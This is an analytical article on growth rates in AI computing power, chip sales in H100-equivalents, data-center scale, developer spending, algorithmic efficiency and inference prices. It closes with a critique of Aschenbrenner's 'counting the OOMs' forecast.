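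The January and October trends differ because only the January one starts early enough to include the sixfold growth of 2023, which Epoch AI attributes to a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Fitting a line to the January sales table from 2024 on gives growth of 2.7× a year, close to October's 2.5×, so most of the apparent slowdown between the two headline figures was already in the data in January.

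The figures below show how the stock changed. They add up the sales of every chip in the same table, in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the rated performance of one H100.

| Third quarter of | Sold in the quarter (H100e) | Growth over a year | Sold since the start of 2022 (H100e) | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 192,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× | 1.04 million | 5.4× |
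| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× | 4.98 million | 4.8× |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 16.5 million | 3.3× |

In the year to September 2025, the stock grew 3.3×, doubling about every 7 months. The January headline was therefore a fair description of the stock's growth at that time, but only by coincidence. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7×.

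The table overstates growth in its first years because it leaves out chips from before 2022, which makes the stock in those years look too small. It also includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. Epoch AI judged that these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at the start of that year and that leaving them out earlier hardly affected the growth rate. But its estimates put them at 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Quarterly sales by Nvidia and Google, which the table covers throughout this period, grew 2.6× in the year to the third quarter of 2024 and 3.1× in the year after, so the slowdown from 3.5× to 2.9× comes entirely from the change in coverage.

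The growth rate also depends on whether incomplete quarters are included. A line fitted to sales from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 rises 3.9× a year. Adding the quarters at either end, for which the table has only part of the sales, lowers the rate to 3.4×. This is closer to the published 3.3×, so Epoch AI may have included those quarters, but it revised the table after publishing that figure.

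It is too early to say whether sales growth has slowed further in 2026. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of July. A single quarter can also overstate growth. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Doubling every quarter would mean growth of 16× a year, a pace that is not expected to last.

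Older and narrower estimates also circulate. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. This happens to match the doubling time in the October headline, which covers a different quantity and period.

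Forecasters can also confuse growth in the stock of computing power with growth in the amount made each year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the stock would grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. It based this on growth in chip efficiency (1.35×) and chip production (1.65×). Multiplied together, those rates give 2.2×, which is the growth rate of newly made computing power. A stock that began accumulating recently grows faster than that, and so far this one has, tripling in 2025.

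### What an H100-equivalent counts

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The speeds are for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero.

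| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.53 |

The number of chips is harder to establish than their speed because most companies do not publish it. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI starts its estimates for Nvidia and AMD with reported revenue, which it divides among chip types. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon.

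Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, although a data center may take months to install them and switch them on. It also never removes old chips from the stock, which makes little difference when growth is fast. If sales grow 2.5× a year, chips more than four years old make up 1/2.5⁴ of everything ever sold, or under 3%. At 1.2× a year they would make up 48%, so keeping them in the count would become a problem if growth slowed that much.

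The main weakness of H100-equivalents is that they measure only arithmetic. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. The B300 counts the same as the B200, although it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together, which doesn't affect a total in H100-equivalents. But to estimate the total memory bandwidth of the chips sold, Epoch AI has to separate the two, which it does by modeling the switch from one to the other with a curve fitted to six public data points.

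### Capacity to run AI agents

Memory matters most when companies run finished models, which is called inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the text so far, called the KV cache. An AI agent working through a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, builds up a lot of text and therefore a large cache.

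A hypothetical chip, roughly like an H100, illustrates the effect. It has 80 GB of memory, takes 24 milliseconds to read all of it, and performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The model takes up 40 GB and needs 8 × 10^10 operations per token. Each agent's cache takes 4 GB, so ten agents fit in the remaining 40 GB. Producing one token for each of them requires 0.4 milliseconds of arithmetic and 24 milliseconds of reading memory. If the two happen at the same time, the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle more than 98% of the time, and the chip produces about 420 tokens per second.

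Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would double its H100-equivalents but add almost nothing to its output. Doubling its memory size and bandwidth would triple its output without changing its H100-equivalents. The model would still take up 40 GB, leaving 120 GB for thirty agents instead of ten, and the chip would still read its whole memory in 24 milliseconds.

Connections between chips matter for a similar reason. Seventy-two chips that each store their own copy of the model can hold 720 agents in total. If fast links let them share a single copy, the same memory can hold 1,430. The chips then have to exchange data for every token, so slow links would cancel the gain.

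*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system with too little memory can leave both its arithmetic units and its memory bandwidth underused, a case that the standard way of analyzing chip performance misses. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, describes serving AI agents as a problem that involves the whole system. Agents reuse much of the same text from one step to the next, so operators save caches, move them between machines and keep the overflow in slower storage.

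To address this problem, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026. The index compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. Jason Li of Epoch AI combined it with the chip sales data to weight each chip by how much agent work it can do. This gave the 4.6× growth in a year mentioned earlier, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing capacity.

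The two rates are 0.66 and 0.41 OOMs per year. The difference of 0.25 OOMs is a factor of 1.8, which is the annual improvement in how much agent work the average unit of 8-bit capacity can do. The 2.6× rate is not enough to determine whether "capacity" means the stock or the flow, since both would grow at about that rate after several years of steady sales growth.

The likely cause is the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, many of which come in racks of 72 with fast links between them. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, suggests how large the effect can be. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt, at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 when running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Based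 on the chips' H100-equivalents and rated power, the gain should be only about 1.3 times. Nvidia's figure is a manufacturer's best result for one model and one standard of service, and software probably contributed to it, but it makes the 1.8 for the average chip look plausible and perhaps even low.

Any measure of inference capacity also depends on what the chips are used for. When Luke Emberson and Sevilla estimated the world's inference capacity for Epoch AI in May 2026, they had to assume a particular model (Kimi K2.6), racks of 72 chips, and requests of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens with replies of 1,000 tokens. Counting H100-equivalents requires none of these assumptions, so the totals are easier to compare across years but less informative about how many agents the world can run.

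### The largest data center

A single AI data center can now hold more computing power than the whole industry sold in any quarter of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, when the first Colossus data center opened in Memphis. That is growth of 3.3× a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude.

The record for AI computing capacity at a single site rises in jumps and stays level between them. Colossus 1 held the record at 100,000 H100e from early September 2024 until 17 February 2025, when an expansion took it to 200,000. Measurements taken between those dates would have shown no growth. Sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta later took the record in turn, and by November 2026 Colossus 2 held it with 1.5 million H100e.

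The size of the largest site equals the world's stock multiplied by that site's share of it. In OOMs per year, then,

growth of the record = growth of the stock + growth of the largest site's share

In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1, had 2.0% of all the computing power in Epoch AI's sales table. A year later the largest was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, with 300,000 H100e, or 1.8%. The share hardly changed because the computing power of the largest site and the total grew at similar rates, 3.0× and 3.3×. This may not continue, since companies might spread their chips over several sites, for example if no single place can supply enough electricity.

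Power is already growing more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is 0.36 OOMs a year. Subtracting that from the 0.52 OOMs a year for computing capacity leaves 0.16, so computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites has grown by about 1.4× a year.

Construction plans point to slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. If that is the next major record, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months from November 2026. A company could still announce a larger site, but a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction would have to start very soon.

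### What one company spends

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter's spending is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, an increase of about two orders of magnitude in little more than three years.

These are growth rates of dollars. AI companies rent much of their capacity, so their spending in a year depends on how many chips they use, new and old, and what each costs to use. It should follow the stock more closely than it follows chip sales:

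spending = world stock × the company's share × price per unit of capacity

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100e in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, which is growth of 4.1×, or 0.61 OOMs, a year. OpenAI's spending grew by 0.48 OOMs a year. If both rates covered the same period, the price of a unit of capacity would have fallen by roughly 0.13 OOMs, or 26%, a year. The price of new chips fell somewhat faster, as one would expect if some of OpenAI's spending pays for older chips.

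| Quantity | Annual multiple | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 |
| World stock, year to September 2025 | 3.3× | 0.52 | 7 |
| Largest data center, computing power | 3.3× | 0.52 | 7 |
| Largest data center, electric power | 2.3× | 0.36 | 10 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 4.1× | 0.61 | 6 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | 0.48 | 8 |
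| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | 0.60 | 6 |

OpenAI's computing power grows faster than the world's stock only when the company's share of that stock rises. If OpenAI's figures are year-end totals, its share was 6.6% in 2023 and 5.6% in 2024. It rose to about 8% in 2025 if the world's stock tripled that year, as Epoch AI says.

The leading AI developers cannot indefinitely increase their computing power faster than the world's stock grows, because their share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they had 25% and grew 4× a year while the stock grew 2.5×, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 each year and reach 100% in about three years. In practice they could not get that far, because other companies also want chips. Josh You of Epoch AI argues that the industry as a whole would eventually have to build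 computing capacity faster than it does now for the leading developers to keep scaling at their recent pace. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, he thinks this would require dramatic changes in the economy.

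## Algorithmic efficiency and the price of a fixed level of performance

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers can count chips, dollars and FLOP, at least in principle, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how much compute the same performance would have required at an earlier date. If a result that took 10^24 FLOP one year takes 10^23 the next, algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold, or by 1 OOM.

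Usually nobody ran the earlier experiment, so the answer depends on assumptions as much as on data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates with error bars that together span 1.1× to 300× a year, or 0.04 to 2.5 OOMs. The dashboard's interval for growth in training compute, 4× to 6×, is only 0.18 OOMs wide. The essay's preferred term is "software progress", because better training data probably accounts for much of the gain.

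The best-known estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency is about 3× a year, or 0.48 OOMs. Epoch AI published it in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Epoch AI fitted all the models with a single formula that relates compute, date and performance. Such formulas can assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could bias the result a lot in either direction.

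### Separating better methods from more compute

A new model usually uses more compute and better methods than the one before, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much each change contributed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of compute and methods by looking at families whose models differ only in size.

They begin by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number for each model. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

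C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute when methods stay the same. Estimating it requires models of several sizes that one developer trained with the same data and algorithms. Enough data was available for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 to a model's capability.

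Once k is known, subtracting k · ln F from a model's capability gives b. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.39, so a year of better methods was worth 0.297 / 0.39 = 0.77 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, or about a 6× increase.

The result is very sensitive to k, which enters the calculation twice. A lower k means that a given increase in compute adds less capability, so growth in compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods must account for more. Each unit of improvement also corresponds to a larger increase in compute. The estimate is 4× a year using the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, and 20× using Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, and their overall range is 1× to 50×. When they follow the models with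 the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

### Following one level of performance

A more direct method doesn't need k. It takes each model that reached a chosen benchmark score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to the logarithms of those compute values. A December 2025 calculation applied this method to models released since 2023, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks.

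| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | OOMs per year | Annual multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26× |
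| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000× |

The headline rate is a weighted average of these slopes, 1.76 OOMs a year. That is about 57×, with the required compute halving roughly every two months. The weights are subjective, and the average depends heavily on the last row. Without it, the other eight slopes average 1.39 OOMs, or 25× a year. The median slope is 1.21 OOMs, or 16×. (It includes three higher scores that had no weight in the average, since each had only two models on its line.)

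The averages changed little when the researcher used different subsets of the data. Using only the most reliable compute estimates gave a weighted average of 47× and a median of 13×. A critic suspected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which both used a lot of compute for their level of performance. Dropping both models lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median at 16×. Starting in July 2024 gave a weighted average of 1.85 OOMs (about 71×) and a median of 1.22 OOMs (about 17×).

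Individual slopes were much less stable. Removing one model at a time gave slopes from 0.89 to 1.52 OOMs a year for a score of 20, and from 0.06 to 7.0 for a score of 10. The critic considered a method with such scattered results unreliable. Ho and colleagues had also tried the method and reported in an appendix that it gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

Some errors would remain after all of these checks. The method picks out the models with the least compute, so it usually excludes overestimates, but a large underestimate can determine the trend. An early version of the calculation gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had apparently understated the compute of a few models. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks. Many newer models reason at length before answering, so they reach a given score with less training compute but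 need more compute for each answer.

After considering other evidence, the researcher who did the calculation gave a final estimate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic's forecast for the same measure over the following year implied 12.7×, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

| Estimate | Data and method | Annual multiple | OOMs per year | Halving time of required compute (months) |
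|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023, one formula for all models | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Effect of compute estimated from Llama families | 6× (1× to 50×) | 0.77 (0 to 1.70) | 4.7 (2.1 to no halving) |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | Same, following the highest b | 9× (3× to 40×) | 0.95 (0.48 to 1.60) | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) |
| Fixed scores, median | Models of 2023–2025, a line for each score | 16× | 1.21 | 3.0 |
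| Fixed scores, weighted average | Same | 57× | 1.76 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026 | Author's judgment, including later training phases | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.30 to 1.70) | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) |

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The fixed-score method measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and may have read how others did it. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of 1.5 OOMs in one step, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

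Progress at the frontier is how much better the best models would become if compute stayed the same and only methods improved. Measuring it directly would require training a huge model with old methods, so researchers instead train small ones that way and extrapolate, or use a formula like the one above. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise the capability of the best models by about 0.3 a year, while the actual rise was 0.55. Better methods would then account for a little over half of the progress, although the 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

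The distinction explains why the two analyses treat distilled models differently. Ho and colleagues excluded them because the compute of the final training run doesn't include the teacher's. The fixed-score calculation included them because any developer trying to catch up can use existing models. It is often impossible to tell from public information whether a model was distilled, so such models are also hard to exclude in practice.

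Catch-up matters most for how soon a capability spreads. Suppose a developer has a hundredth of the compute that went into a leading model, a gap of 2 OOMs. At 0.48 OOMs a year, it would need 4.2 years to match that model. At the median catch-up rate of 1.21 OOMs a year it would need 20 months, and at 1.76 it would need 14 months. These figures don't measure how far ahead the leading developers would be by then.

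### What the agreeing estimates measure

Some well-known estimates of algorithmic progress seem to agree. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute required for a given performance had halved about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated 3× a year, or 7.6 months. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the three figures measure different things. (Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.)

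His objection to Epoch AI's figure is that some improvements become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, provides the evidence by comparing the Transformer with an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The Transformer's advantage grew by 0.42 OOMs for each OOM of compute. If that trend continued at larger scales, a field that adopted the Transformer once and then increased its training compute by 0.7 OOMs a year would appear to gain 0.29 OOMs, or about 2×, in algorithmic efficiency every year without inventing anything else.

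Those experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. The paper extrapolates the results to 10^23 FLOP and estimates progress of 2.23× a year at that scale. In its essay, Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but is wary of extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. It also notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. Improvements that depend on scale cannot easily explain this, but better data probably can.

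Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of 4× a year hard to believe because it would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Amodei offered it as a guess about the current rate and cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, but Byrnes thinks the total would be implausibly large even if progress had started more slowly. He suspects that Amodei includes some gains that an outsider would record as more compute or better chips. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings for training it, have added up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks better data matters a great deal but cannot say how much.

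Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 0.40 OOMs a year. He attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to learning algorithms, 2.5× to code better suited to the hardware and 8× to data. The split is guesswork, but if the hardware figure is about right, the other factors together contributed 100× in seven years, which is 0.29 OOMs, or 1.9×, a year. This is slow for a catch-up rate, but it comes from a single small model, where gains that grow with scale would hardly show up.

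Byrnes accepts the estimate in *The Price of Progress* but points out that it concerns the cost of inference, not training. He thinks distillation is the main cause of the falling cost. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them also improve and reach scores that used to require a large model.

### What it costs to use a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. They usually charge by the token, but what a user needs is a completed task:

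price per task = price per token × tokens per task

If the price per token falls tenfold and a new model uses three times as many tokens, the price per task falls by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 OOMs, or 3.3×. Models that reason at length use many more tokens. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, beat the older model with about a tenth of the training compute. Yet it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token.

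In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of tokens at a fixed level of performance fell 9×, 40× or 900× a year, depending on the level. These rates are 0.95, 1.6 and 2.95 OOMs a year, so the fastest is about three times the slowest when measured in OOMs and a hundred times the slowest when expressed as a multiple.

Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available token price, with data from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted

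ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · (score) + β₂ · t

where the score is on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a constant score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would have no reason to use the others.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 5.3× a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4× to 11.5×. On a mathematics benchmark it fell 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, it fell 4.7×, but the interval runs from 0.68× to 32×, so the price may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the results as 5× to 10× a year. They attribute the gap between this range and Epoch AI's fastest rates to the extra tokens that newer models use and to their own later starting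 date and larger sample.

A falling price can reflect thinner profit margins as well as better technology. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so no seller can add much markup. Prices for these models fell 4.6× a year on the science questions and 4.7× a year on mathematics. Dividing by the improvement in hardware gave 3.2× and 3.3×, the source of their "about 3×" figure.

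The hardware adjustment contains a small error. Rahman found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which lowers the cost of a given amount of performance by 23%. Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a 30% fall in cost, so they divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43, instead of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would give 3.5× and 3.6×. The difference is 0.04 OOMs, far less than the statistical uncertainty.

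Restricting the sample to the best offers has a much larger effect. Among all open-weight models, the price on the science questions fell only 1.2× a year before any adjustment, and the interval includes a price increase. The 3× figure therefore describes how fast the lowest price for a given score fell, not the price of the typical model on sale.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports an index of posted token prices from February 2024 to August 2026 that comes closer to covering the whole market. The index weights all models equally, however widely they are used, and adjusts for each model's capability. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it fell by 0.73 a year in natural logarithms, which is 0.32 OOMs, or 2.1×. Following each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a fall of only 0.10 a year in the same units, because most of the progress comes from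 better models at old prices, which that method misses.

The adjustment for capability is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Zhu flagged six older benchmarks whose scores were suspicious, possibly because the questions had leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new capability scores. But it slowed the measured fall in price from 0.73 to about 0.24 a year, because a price index depends on the distances between models' scores, and those distances changed.

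| Estimate | What the price is for | Annual fall | OOMs per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest case | Tokens, at a fixed level of performance | 9× | −0.95 | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI, fastest case | Same | 900× | −2.95 | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | A benchmark run, best offers | 5.3× | −0.73 | 5.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Same | 11.7× | −1.07 | 3.4 |
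| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | Same, open-weight models, hardware gains removed | 3.2× to 3.3× | −0.51 | 7 |
| Zhu, all benchmarks | Tokens, all models, adjusted for capability | 2.1× | −0.32 | 11 |
| Zhu, without the six flagged benchmarks | Same | 1.3× | −0.10 | 35 |

Bills can rise even when the price of a fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running these benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because the models being tested were larger and reasoned for longer.

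### Annual rates from less than a year of data

Many of these rates come from short periods. A price that falls tenfold (1 OOM) in four months is falling at a rate of 3 OOMs, or 1,000×, a year. But the observed fall is only tenfold, and the price would have to fall tenfold twice more in the next eight months to reach 1,000×.

The fixed-score calculation's figure of 30,000× a year annualizes a trend from less than seven months of 2025, during which the fitted compute fell by about 2.5 OOMs, or a little over 300×. The trend line starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same score with roughly a tenth of the compute. Developers had obviously not made an OOM of algorithmic progress in that week; Anthropic had used less compute than xAI for a similar result. Without Grok 3, the slope is still 3.5 OOMs a year.

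Including less reliable compute estimates produced an even stranger figure for a score of 50. The line starts with Grok 4, covers nine weeks and falls by 16.4 OOMs a year, a factor of 2.65 × 10^16. After a year at that rate, a developer could match a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP with about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in a few hundred-thousandths of a second.

Short periods also magnify errors in annual growth rates. If one compute estimate is wrong by a factor of 2, the measured change is off by 0.30 OOMs. The annual rate is then off by 0.1 OOMs a year (a factor of 1.26) if the change is measured over three years, and by 0.9 OOMs a year (a factor of 8) if it is measured over four months.

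Zhu's attempt to measure the price per task shows that the choice of window length can change whether tasks or tokens appear to get cheaper faster. The index links regressions on overlapping windows of several months. With seven-month windows, tokens became about 40% cheaper a year while completed tasks became 60% more expensive. With thirteen-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token, but only five monthly changes remained, fewer than the twelve Zhu's rule required. Zhu reports this reversal but does not count it as evidence. The seven-month result is also weak, because the interval for the price per task includes a fall and the interval for the gap between the two rates only just excludes zero.

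The problem is worst at the highest levels of performance, because models have only just reached them. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores on the science questions and 1.7 a year for the lowest. Some of that difference is probably real, but the price data for a new level may cover only the period when developers first rush to copy an expensive model, whereas the data for an old level start after the easiest savings have been made.

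In the fixed-score calculation, only the lines for scores of 5, 15 and 20 cover more than two years. Their slopes are 1.20, 1.04 and 0.93 OOMs a year, lower than all the others in the weighted average. All three lines start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. Earlier, weaker models had probably passed 5, and perhaps 15, but they are missing from the data, so the lines for 5 and 15 start too high. The line for 20 is the best of the three, with eight models over 28 months, and gives a catch-up rate of about 9× a year.

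## Adding the rates together: Aschenbrenner's "Counting the OOMs"

Some forecasters add growth in training compute to growth in algorithmic efficiency to predict what future AI models will be able to do. In the best-known example, *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He called his method "counting the OOMs".

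The quantity he counts is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a new model uses 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, and better methods make each FLOP worth 100 of GPT-4's. The new model has 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. Since the two factors multiply, their OOMs add:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

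Aschenbrenner put growth in physical compute and in algorithmic efficiency at about 0.5 OOMs a year each, so effective compute grows by about 1 OOM, or 10×, a year. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps from a trained model, for example by giving it tools. He left these gains out of the total.

### The sum

The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, begins with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute were 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner put the growth at 3,000× to 10,000×. Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year would add 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, but he allowed for as little as 1 OOM because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

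| Source of growth (OOMs) | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess about 5) |
| Unhobbling, not in the sum | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The best guess of 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000, about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could fully automate his job or his friends' jobs.

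Aschenbrenner's two rates fall short of his best guess of 100,000×, or 5 OOMs. Four years at a combined 1 OOM a year gives 4 OOMs, or 10,000×. The total reaches 5 OOMs if training compute grows by 3 OOMs, the top of his range, or if the count covers the five years from the end of GPT-4's pretraining in 2022.

Aschenbrenner also assumes that compute will grow more slowly than it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when training compute grew by roughly 0.9 OOMs a year, almost twice his long-run rate. He says OpenAI had spare hardware when it scaled up to GPT-3, but later models needed new and much larger clusters, an explanation much like Epoch AI's for the slowdown after 2018. Another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would therefore have to rely more on better algorithms.

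### His two inputs against later estimates

Aschenbrenner's figure for compute now looks low. Epoch AI's current estimate is 0.7 OOMs a year, but it covers growth since 2020, so it includes models he already knew about. Growth since GPT-4 is a better test. Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 2.3 years later, a growth rate of 0.6 OOMs a year.

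For compute to grow by 2 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, a developer would have to train a model with about four times Grok 4's compute. Growth of 3 OOMs, the top of Aschenbrenner's range, would take 42 times. If compute keeps growing by 0.7 OOMs a year from July 2025, it will reach 54 times Grok 4's by the end of 2027, which is more than enough for 3 OOMs.

Aschenbrenner took his efficiency figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the same study that Epoch AI's estimate of 0.48 OOMs a year comes from, so the match between the two doesn't confirm his figure. He also cited an older estimate of about 0.5 for image recognition. Other estimates published since then vary too widely to confirm or refute his figure.

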